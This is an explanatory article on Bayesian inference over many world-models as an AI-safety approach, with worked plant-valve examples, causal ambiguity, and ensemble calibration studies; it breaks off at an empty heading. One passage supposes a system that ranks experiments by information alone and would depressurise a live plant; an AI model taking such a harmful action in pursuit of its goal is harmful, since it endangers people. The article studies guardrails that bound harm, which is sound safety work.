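# Keeping many explanations instead of one: Bayesian posteriors over world-models for safer AI decisions

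## What does it mean to keep many explanations instead of one fitted model?

Most machine-learning systems are trained to produce a single model, which is one setting of the numbers inside a neural network that fits the training data well. Bayesian inference over world-models instead keeps a collection of candidate explanations of the data. Each explanation is weighted by how simple it is and how well it accounts for the data, and contributes to predictions in proportion to its weight. The mathematics is old, but since 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has argued that AI safety needs it, with Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and other collaborators.

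Bengio and Hu point out in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that finite data are generally consistent with many world-models, and that a system relying on just one of them can be "confidently wrong". Engineers can program a system to stop and ask a human whenever its estimate of danger is uncertain, but that safeguard does nothing if the system holds a single explanation and the action looks safe under it.

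### From prior to posterior

In this literature, a theory is a candidate account of how the data came about, precise enough to give a probability to every possible observation. For example, "the pump fails on any given day with probability 0.03" is a theory, but "the pump is unreliable" is not, because it doesn't specify any probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines a theory simply as a probability distribution over observations. A world-model is a theory, or a weighted collection of theories, used to predict what will happen, including after an action.

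Each theory starts with a prior, the weight it has before anyone looks at the data. It also has a likelihood, which is the probability that the theory gives to the data actually observed. (The likelihood is easy to read backwards: it is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and not the probability that the theory is true.) Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the theory's weight after the data. With $\tau$ for a theory and $D$ for the data,

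$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

In words: multiply each theory's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total over all theories so that the weights add up to one. If the observations are independent of each other under a theory, its likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to them one by one. A long record therefore has a tiny likelihood under every theory, the true one included. Only the ratios count:

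$$\frac{P(\tau_1 \mid D)}{P(\tau_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid \tau_1)}{P(D \mid \tau_2)}$$

### A valve and a falling gauge

Suppose that in an industrial plant's logs, the pressure often falls while a certain valve is open. Three theories could explain this pattern. Under T1, opening the valve lowers the pressure. Under T2, operators open the valve when the pressure is already falling. Under T3, the two are unrelated and the pattern is a coincidence. The numbers below are invented, but any Bayesian system would do the same arithmetic with them.

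| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the logs | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: valve lowers pressure | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 | about 0.90 |
| T2: falling pressure prompts operators | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | about 0.10 |
| T3: unrelated | 0.50 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | about 0.0005 |

T3 started with the highest probability, but its posterior probability is now close to zero. The logs are 2,000 times more probable under T1 than under T3, which outweighs any modest prior advantage. The logs are equally probable under T1 and T2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior ratio between those two theories stays at the prior ratio of nine to one.

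The usual way to fit a single model is maximum likelihood, which picks the explanation that makes the data most probable. Here T1 and T2 tie at 0.02. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observes that ordinary training objectives do not penalise a learner for breaking such a tie by putting all its belief in one explanation, and the choice can be arbitrary. The data do not favour T1, but if training leans even slightly towards the explanation with the higher prior, it settles on T1. The fitted model then keeps only T1, and the weight of T2 drops from 0.10 to zero, although no entry in the logs counts against T2.

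Even a correctly calculated posterior can favor a false theory. If T2 is true, the calculation above puts nine tenths of the weight on the wrong theory. That nine-to-one ratio comes entirely from the prior. Someone who started T1 and T2 at 0.25 each would end with almost exactly one half on each from the same logs. Keeping many explanations only means that a possible theory stays under consideration, with a probability attached, until evidence rules it out.

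### Answering a question with all the theories at once

To predict anything from the posterior, a Bayesian takes each theory's prediction, multiplies it by that theory's posterior, and adds up the results. This average is the posterior predictive. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$,

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, \tau)$$

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues compares keeping many explanations to consulting a committee. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence and gives a forecast. Averaging the forecasts amounts to a vote in which members with more plausible theories get more weight.

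Suppose an operator at the plant opens the valve while the pressure is steady, and we want the probability that the pressure will fall within the next minute. T1 gives, say, 0.9. Under T2 and T3 the valve has no effect, so both give only the rate at which the pressure drops anyway, say 0.1. The weighted average is about 0.82, while the single fitted model would give 0.9.

That difference is small, which should temper any hope that averaging alone will transform a system's forecasts. The fitted model also loses the distinction between two kinds of doubt. Even if T1 is certainly true, the pressure fails to fall one time in ten. That doubt comes from chance, and more evidence about which theory is right will not reduce it. The gap between T1's 0.9 and T2's 0.1 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence about which theory is right, and the right evidence would remove it. The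 average of 0.82 mixes the two kinds of doubt, but the weighted list of theories keeps them separate, so the list can inform a cautious decision about the valve in a way the average cannot.

### Where the prior comes from

Only the prior separated T1 from T2, so its source matters. The usual proposal is to give shorter theories a higher prior. In his February 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests writing each hypothesis as a computer program and making its prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its description in bits. Each additional bit halves the prior, so T1's nine-to-one advantage over T2 corresponds to a description about three bits shorter, and a theory that takes ten more bits to state starts out 1,024 times less probable.

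The attraction of this prior is that it excludes no theory for being too long. Long theories start with a much lower prior probability, but enough data can overcome that. Its weakness is that length depends on the language. A theory that takes one line in the vocabulary of plant engineers may take a page in another, so the two vocabularies give different priors. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave open whether the Bayesian formalism is neutral enough between theories. When the data separate theories sharply, as they do T1 and T3, a shift of a few bits in the prior hardly matters. The data do not separate T1 from T2 in this way, so their relative probabilities depend on the choice of language.

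### Three things called ensembles

The proposal is easy to mistake for a more familiar method, because machine-learning researchers already have ways of using more than one model and use the word "ensemble" loosely.

The most common kind of ensemble is a handful of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Each ends up with different weights (the numbers inside the network), and engineers treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. Ten such networks, trained on the plant logs, could all learn that an open valve goes with falling pressure, but none would contain a component identifiable as T1 or T2. If eight of the ten behaved as though T1 were true, that would describe the results of ten training runs and would not by itself make the posterior of T1 equal to 0.8.

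A Bayesian neural network is one network with a probability distribution over its weights. It uses Bayes' rule to update a prior into a posterior, but the candidates are settings of weights. Two different settings can compute exactly the same predictions (swapping two of the network's internal units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged), and a setting of weights does not specify what causes what. According to the 2025 paper, most past work that combined deep learning with Bayesian modelling took this approach.

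Bengio and his collaborators want a distribution over explicit explanations. They use a single network that produces one theory per run, and ideally each theory turns up in proportion to its posterior probability. Two thousand runs on the plant logs would yield T1 about 1,800 times, T2 about 200 times and T3 perhaps once. In the 2025 design, each sample describes a piece of a causal model, consisting of a set of variables, their values, and which of them directly cause which.

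The 2025 paper contrasts explanations with distributions over network weights in only a few sentences. Bengio gave more of the reasoning in the February 2024 post. A network trained in the ordinary way embodies some hypothesis about the world, but nobody knows how to read it out, whereas people could inspect a theory written in something close to natural language. They could also check that the collection includes the theories science already has, which would at least limit the system's blind spots to the ones humans share. Causal theories also predict what happens when someone intervenes, which is hard to judge from the past. The 2025 paper adds that the rules of the board game Go fit on a page, while playing it well takes a large neural network, so a learner that looks for the rules may need far less data than one that tries to learn the answers directly.

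These are decent reasons to want explicit theories, but they aren't evidence that a distribution over weights would give worse warnings. Some things worth knowing may also have no short, readable explanation. Where a full theory is hard to put into words, Bengio would settle for concepts that people can understand, even if the relations between them stay numerical.

### Where the idea comes from

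Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea of keeping many explanations to two seemingly conflicting pieces of advice. Epicurus, around 300 BC, advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, while Ockham's razor, as they state it, keeps only the simplest. A prior that favours short descriptions combines the two by giving simpler theories more weight without discarding any consistent theory. Solomonoff (1964) introduced the mathematical form in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. He derived prior probabilities from the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print the data. He acknowledges in the abstract that the paper offers few rigorous results, which later work supplied.

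Statisticians came to the same average for a more practical reason. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) complained that analysts typically select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes their conclusions overconfident and their decisions riskier than they think. The remedy was to average over the models. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) give the formula in their review of the method; it is the posterior predictive with statistical models in place of theories.

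The gains in practice could be small. A discussant in the same issue as Hoeting and colleagues re-examined their example of sorting patients with liver disease by risk. The death rate among patients classed as high-risk was 81% for averaging, 75% for a standard selection procedure and 72% for the single most probable model, with standard errors of five or six points. The discussant called this "hardly a rousing victory" and suspected that averaging matters less as data accumulate relative to the number of variables. That seems right when more data can distinguish the models. But T1 and T2 fit the plant logs equally well, and more of the same logs would not distinguish them, so averaging would keep its advantage there.

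Bengio brought the idea to AI safety in May 2023 with *AI Scientists*, which described systems that form a posterior over theories and answer questions by averaging over them, without acting in the world. A February 2024 post described using the plausible hypotheses to veto dangerous actions. The Bayesian oracle paper followed that August, along with the post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, which stressed that hypotheses can agree about the past and still differ about the future. A February 2025 paper combined these ideas into a full research plan under the name Scientist AI.

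The definition of an explanation has changed from computer programs to probability distributions to pieces of causal models. Most recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a posterior over a vast set of natural-language statements, each of them true or false. For example, the system would estimate the probability of "Opening this valve lowers the pressure" together with that of every statement connected to it. The paper calls such a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects of those answers. It adds that an honest predictor can still be wrong if there is too little data, the prior is bad, or none of its candidate explanations is correct.

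## Can a posterior settle what causes what?

The plant logs could not distinguish T1 (opening the valve lowers the pressure) from T2 (operators open the valve when the pressure is already falling), because the two theories disagree only about what would happen if someone opened the valve regardless of the pressure. This problem is called causal ambiguity, and it arises when different cause-and-effect structures fit the same observations equally well. A posterior keeps both explanations, but choosing between them takes an experiment or an extra assumption.

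### Seeing and doing

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Add a probability for each variable given its parents, and the graph fixes the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

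An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable from outside. To work out its effect, hold $X$ at $x$, delete the factor for $X$, and leave all the other factors alone:

$$P(v \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{i:\, V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) \quad \text{for } v \text{ in which } X = x$$

Every combination in which $X$ takes another value gets probability zero. Deleting the factor for $X$ amounts to cutting the arrows into $X$. Once an engineer opens the valve on a timer, whatever normally prompts operators to open it no longer affects whether it is open. The ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$, by contrast, covers only the minutes in which the valve happened to be open. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) calls a graph causal if the factor-deleting recipe gives the right answer for every intervention.

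A simplified record has two variables, the valve $X$ (open or shut) and the pressure $Y$ (falling or steady). The valve is open and the pressure is falling in 40% of minutes, and the valve is shut and the pressure is steady in another 40%. The valve is open with steady pressure in 10%, and shut with falling pressure in the remaining 10%. So the pressure falls in 80% of the minutes when the valve is open. At least three graphs reproduce these figures exactly.

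| Graph | What happens in the plant | P(falling) if someone forces the valve open | P(open) if someone forces the pressure down |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | The valve lowers the pressure | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y → X | Operators respond to falling pressure | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| X ← Z → Y | A pump fault Z lowers the pressure and also triggers a controller that opens the valve | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the third graph, suppose the fault is present in half of all minutes, the controller opens the valve in exactly those minutes, and the pressure falls in 80% of the faulty minutes and 20% of the others. Multiplying out gives the same 40, 10, 10 and 40. Forcing the valve open would distinguish the first graph from the other two, but telling those two apart would require forcing the pressure as well.

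Two graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independencies, meaning the same list of statements like "once you know B, learning A tells you nothing more about C". X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent because neither implies any independence. With three variables, the chain A → B → C, the reversed chain and the fork A ← B → C are all equivalent. The collider A → B ← C is not, since it makes A and C independent until B is known. Passive data can therefore settle some causal questions, and a collider is the standard case. (The pump-fault graph has an extra variable, so it isn't strictly Markov equivalent to the other two, but it fits a record of X and Y just as well.)

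Richens and Everitt note that it is in general impossible to recover the direction of causation between two variables from their joint distribution without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. If every candidate theory has that form, the two directions usually give different likelihoods, and the posterior can put more probability on one. That result is only as reliable as the assumption, which came from whoever wrote the list of theories.

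### More logs of the same kind

Suppose the plant collects $n$ more days of logs, independent of each other under each theory. The ratio between T1 and T2 becomes

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid D)}{P(T_2 \mid D)} = \frac{0.45}{0.05} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid T_1)}{P(d_i \mid T_2)} = 9 \times 1^n = 9$$

A million days of logs would rule out T3, the coincidence theory, and leave T1 and T2 at 0.90 and 0.10. More data removes the influence of the prior only between theories that predict different data, and T1 and T2 predict the same logs. The forecast of 0.82 for a deliberate opening of the valve would have been 0.5 if T1 and T2 had started with equal priors, and no quantity of logs would bring the two forecasts together.

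The posterior does at least list the theories that are still competing, and engineers can use that list to design a test.

### A trial on a test rig

Engineers build a rig with the same kind of valve. The pressure on the rig is less stable than in the plant, and falls within a given minute with probability 0.3 even when nobody touches anything. The engineers toss a coin to decide when to open the valve, so the opening can't be a response to the gauge. Under T1, the pressure falls with probability 0.9 after they open the valve. Under T2, the valve does nothing, so the probability is still 0.3.

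If the pressure falls, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, and the odds on T1 rise from 9:1 to 27:1. The probabilities of T1 and T2 move from 0.90 and 0.10 to about 0.964 and 0.036. If the pressure stays steady, the ratio is 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, and the odds drop to 9:7, or probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.44. A single trial can therefore remove most of T1's advantage, which no amount of logging could change. If T2 is true, a typical run of ten trials would have three falls and seven steady readings, reducing the probability of T1 to about 0.0003.

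All this depends on using the coin to decide when to open the valve. If the engineer opened it whenever the needle dipped, the trial would only produce more data like the logs. The rig also has to work like the plant in the respects that matter, and the claim that it does is itself a theory. The pump-fault explanation also predicts 0.3 on the rig, so a system that considers only T1 and T2 would treat the result as evidence for T2 alone, when it supports the pump-fault explanation too.

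### Choosing what to test

A posterior can also rank experiments before anyone runs them. The usual score is expected information gain. First measure the current uncertainty by its entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_k \pi_k \log_2 \pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the posterior weight of theory $k$. Then work out what the entropy would be after each possible result $r$ of experiment $e$, and average over the results:

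$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = H(\pi) - \sum_r P(r \mid e)\, H(\pi \mid r, e)$$

With T1 at 0.90 and T2 at 0.10, the entropy is 0.47 bits. On the rig, the pressure falls with probability 0.84, which lowers the entropy to 0.22 bits. Otherwise it stays steady, which raises the entropy to 0.99 bits. A good experiment can therefore leave a system less certain than before, though it cannot do so on average. The expected gain here is about 0.12 bits, while another day of logs has an expected gain of exactly zero for this pair.

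Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 Scientist AI paper that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs in this way, so automated science doesn't need an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The arithmetic supports this on a small scale, because the score uses only the theories' predictions and their weights.

It also leaves out danger. Suppose the engineers could instead bleed off pressure in the running plant and see whether operators open the valve, which they do with probability 0.95 under T2 and 0.05 under T1. The expected gain is then about 0.30 bits, more than twice the rig's, so a system ranking experiments by information alone would choose to depressurise a working plant. The system could reject experiments with too high a probability of harm, but that probability often depends on the theories the experiment is supposed to separate. If the engineers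 fear that opening the valve drains a cooling line, opening it on the live plant to find out could cause the accident they fear. The rig avoids this problem because a failure there does little harm. Some questions can't be tested on a rig, and for those the ambiguity stays in the posterior and any decision has to allow for it.

### When more information made an imitator worse

Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy an expert by predicting what the expert did from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of how causal ambiguity makes it fail. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one sees the dashboard and the other has it masked out. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network that sees it can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. That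 network drives worse than the one with less information, because on the road the light comes on only after the car brakes.

The experiments introduced this problem into five control tasks: MountainCar (getting an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version, but not the original, the learner also saw the previous action, which was drawn on the screen as a symbol in the Atari games. The networks had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, and both versions predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When put in control, the confounded learners either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the originals or never did as well. In Pong, the confounded network scored lower in the game even though it had lower error on held-out demonstrations.

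An expert's last action predicts the next one very well, so copying it fits the recordings. Once the network is driving, the last action is its own and gives it no new information about the road. The same pattern appears in a driving simulation by Wang and others, which de Haan and colleagues cite. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove a little over half as far (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

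The remedy was to stop choosing one graph. Each input either causes the expert's action or doesn't, so $n$ inputs give $2^n$ candidate graphs. The team trained a single network that takes a graph as an extra input and ignores whatever that graph marks as irrelevant, with a graph drawn at random for each training example. The result is one network holding a driving policy for every graph. They then narrowed the candidates down in two ways:

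- Ask the expert. They collected situations, picked the ones where the policies for different graphs disagreed most, and asked the expert what to do there. Graphs whose policies matched the answers gained weight.
- Run the policies. They let the policy for a sampled graph play a whole episode, and gave more weight to graphs that earned more reward.

Running the policies brought performance on MountainCar and Hopper close to that on the original versions within tens of episodes, while a rival method called GAIL needed about 1,500 on Hopper. In both tasks the search ended on the correct graph. Running the policies also closed the performance gap on Pong and UpNDown with an original learner that had the same compressed image input. Expert queries worked on MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer questions than the established method DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands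 on Hopper to reach similar rewards. They were ineffective on the Atari games.

A side comparison gives the most useful evidence of what a posterior can do by itself. The team computed an approximate Bayesian posterior over graphs from the demonstrations alone and used it as the starting point for the interventions. This helped in the early episodes of MountainCar but not on Hopper, and nearly all of the improvement came from intervening. A standard test for causes in passive data would have missed both true causes in MountainCar and concluded that there were none. Once the previous state and action were known, the true causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of further information about the expert's action, while the irrelevant variable carried 0.027.

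This evidence should be treated with caution, because weighting graphs by reward is a search for a policy that works, and only loosely a posterior over what causes the expert's actions. It also lets policies built on wrong graphs take control, which is harmless in Pong. De Haan and colleagues proposed weighting by reward partly because a human driver can't always be put into the dangerous situations a learner might meet, but on a real road it would put the learner into them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that the tests used simplified environments with the misleading variable added by hand, and that the method needs access to the environment during training. The underlying problem also occurs when learners aren't copying experts. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), describes robots that learned what people want from pairwise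 comparisons and made the same kind of mistake, even with large numbers of comparisons.

### What robust behaviour requires

De Haan and colleagues showed that particular learners fail when they get the causes wrong. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that any agent that performs well under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent performs well if its regret, the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best possible policy, stays below some bound $\delta$ after every change. An optimal agent's model is exact. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$. An approximate model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

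The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Picture an alarm that decides each minute whether to predict a fall in pressure, and scores points for being right. Tell it that the engineers will apply intervention A with probability $p$ and intervention B otherwise. If predicting a fall has an expected advantage of $\Delta_A$ under A and $\Delta_B$ under B, the alarm's best choice flips where

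$$p\,\Delta_A + (1 - p)\,\Delta_B = 0$$

The value of $p$ at the flip gives the ratio of $\Delta_A$ to $\Delta_B$. With enough mixtures of interventions, the flips determine every arrow and every probability that affects the score.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables. A local intervention changes one variable regardless of the values of the others, and the agent is told which change has occurred. The best policy must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to, and the theorem excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments. The agent's decision must also have no effect on the variables that determine its score. An alarm can meet this condition, but an operator who controls the valve does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such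 cases but don't prove it. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge, and shows that an optimal agent concerned only with the next step need not learn how its actions change the world.

Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, so their theorem doesn't promise that capable systems will work out the causes. It implies that a system with only the plant logs cannot have low regret under every intervention, however it was built and however many theories it holds. This is true even if it holds both T1 and T2. But regret measures performance, and a system that leaves the valve alone because of T2 can have high regret without hurting anyone.

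### Language models that run their own tests

Since 2025 several groups have tested whether language models can run the experiments themselves. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts models in a synthetic laboratory where a hidden causal graph links the properties of crystals. The model gets some measurements, may adjust one property at a time on one crystal, and must predict the resonance frequency of another. Accurate prediction from passive data was again a poor sign that the model had the causes right. On six-variable graphs, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted correctly in 92% of cases from observations alone, but scored only 0.47 out of 1 on recovering the graph's arrows. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80%, but its arrow score rose to 0.80.

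Many runs failed because the model stopped early. Successful and failed runs alike left about half of the permitted interventions unused, and the failed ones tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the model had already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%. This problem is simpler than causal ambiguity, because the data already made those hypotheses less likely than the alternatives, and a correctly calculated posterior would have discarded them.

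In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a machine that switches on when the right objects are placed on it. Each possible explanation specifies which of four objects are active and whether any one of them is enough or all of them must be present. There are 32 such explanations, so five yes-or-no tests would be enough to find the right one if each test halved the list. The rule requiring all the active objects is harder to identify, because seeing the machine switch on with A and B on it doesn't rule out that A alone or B alone would be enough.

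| | Solved, "all together" rule | Solved, "any one" rule |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models still lag behind the best human explorers, but those explorers are six people selected for having got everything right. GPT-5 comfortably beat the average participant. An earlier paper, *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, 2025), found that language models favour "any one" rules and reported a method that reduces the bias. In Bayesian terms, the bias acts like a prior weighted toward those rules, and the table suggests that it had largely disappeared in the strongest model but not in the weaker ones.

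People who watched someone else's tests did worse than the people who chose them. Under the "all together" rule, 45% of those who watched identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose. Both groups had the same evidence, and Bayes' rule would have given both the same posterior, so it evidently matters to a human learner who picks the experiment.

Hidden common causes may be a particular weak spot for language models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested more than 20 models on deliberately underspecified causal puzzles. Most reasoned in a more rule-like way than people, who seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. Ignoring such causes keeps answers tidy, but it would also leave the pump fault off the list.

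Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, move the weighing of hypotheses out of the language model. The model proposes candidate graphs, a separate program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and Bayes' rule updates the graphs' weights. They report that this method beats fine-tuned models by an average of 24% on a new benchmark with up to 24 variables. But the correct answer to every item in that benchmark is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score perfectly. They also state that a chain and a fork are not Markov equivalent, which is wrong by their own definition.

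The larger difficulty is that the answers come from a language model rather than from experiments. The program queries the model about what would happen if someone forced a variable to a new value, but nobody makes the change. The proof that the method converges assumes the model's predictions are right more often than not. For the plant, the model could provide only a prediction about valves, and the program would count each further prediction as a new experimental result.

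## Do ensembles prevent confident errors in unfamiliar situations?

An experiment can separate T1 from T2, but a deployed system will also be used in situations that nobody tested. Engineers want it to be less confident in those situations, so they usually train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Such ensembles make fewer confident errors than single networks when the inputs change, but they don't prevent them all, because the members often make the same mistake. Work from 2025 and 2026 finds these shared mistakes on a large scale in language models.

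### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning fresh examples of the same kind as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on this test.

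The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In the standard model, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives 0.2, as does a rate of 0.7 with two. Both pairs fit the early counts, but the first implies a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second about 5%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same model they were fitting, so a correct explanation was available, but the forecast still depended on the fitting program's starting value for $D$.

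They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model called BiT, all starting from the same pretrained network. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

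| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs, the usual test, did not predict which copies would do better on corrupted ones. Two copies also gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet's photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same object categories.

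That rise in disagreement makes ensembles promising. But the table also shows that most of the failure was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, while the choice of seed changed the result by two or three points.

Stated confidence can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth type.

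### Why confidence stays high far from the data

A classifier computes a score $s$ and converts it into a probability, typically with the formula $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between two answers, and the formula does not account for the input's distance from the training data.

Suppose a classifier at the plant has learned from gauge readings between 4 and 6 bar that low pressure means a leak, and its score is $4 \times (5 - p)$ for a reading $p$. At 4 bar it gives a leak a probability of 0.98. At 0 bar the score is 20, and the probability is within about two parts in a billion of certainty. A reading of zero may well mean that the gauge is broken, but the classifier's training data included no broken gauges. Large networks behave similarly. Many are built from straight-line pieces, so far enough out in a given direction a single piece applies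 and the score usually keeps growing. Training penalises errors only on the training examples, not on inputs far from them.

An ensemble of such classifiers may not help. If ten of them have boundaries between 4.9 and 5.1 bar and slopes between 3 and 5, their predicted probabilities of a leak range from about 0.38 to 0.62 at 5 bar, in the middle of the data, but are all close to 1 at 0 bar, where there are no data.

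*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports this in networks trained on handwritten digits. Most of the methods compared, including Bayesian ones, gave confident answers to images from a collection that contained no digits. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides every score by a constant chosen on held-out data, but dividing the plant classifier's score by two would still leave it 99.995% sure at 0 bar.

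### What the training objective rewards

T1 and T2 tied on likelihood, so maximum likelihood could select either. The 2025 Scientist AI paper considers the same kind of tie where harm is at stake. Suppose explanations A and B fit the data equally well, but a proposed action causes harm with probability 0.8 under A and never under B. A learner puts weight $q$ on A and $1 - q$ on B. Every value of $q$ gives the data the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood allows $q = 0$, which makes the estimated probability of harm zero.

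A posterior objective compares $q$ with the posterior itself. If A and B have equal priors, one common measure of the mismatch is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q) = q \log_2 \frac{q}{0.5} + (1 - q) \log_2 \frac{1 - q}{0.5}$$

This is zero only at $q = 0.5$ and rises to one bit if the learner drops either explanation. At the minimum, the estimated harm probability is 0.4. Bengio and colleagues compare the difference to one in reinforcement learning, where a learner that maximises reward can settle on any one successful strategy, while a learner that matches the reward must find all of them. They apply the same reasoning to instructions. A system that keeps several plausible readings of a safety rule can reject an action that is dangerous under only one of them.

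The argument is sound, but the pressure to cover an explanation weakens as its posterior weight falls. If A had a posterior of 0.01, the penalty for dropping it would be about 0.015 bits on this measure. And no objective can make a learner cover an explanation it cannot produce.

An ordinary ensemble doesn't even have this pressure. Each network minimises its own training error, and the ensemble covers rival explanations only if different random seeds happen to lead networks to them. Experiments on ensembles therefore test a weaker method than the one Bengio and colleagues propose, though far more experiments have been done on ensembles than on their method.

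### Ten networks instead of one

Ovadia and colleagues ran the standard comparison in 2019. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures, then tested them on versions of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five intensities. They measured calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A classifier that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a gap of 0.20.

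| Average calibration gap | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10), median corruption | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Small pictures, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median corruption | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Most of this large gain came from the first five ensemble members. A single network with twice as many filters per layer did no better than the original, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain.

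This benefit did not appear on every dataset. On advertising clicks, the ensemble's median gap was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the single network. In another test, classifiers were trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested on sequences from those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, less than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. Every method got worse as the data became less similar to the training set.

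### A closer approximation that did worse

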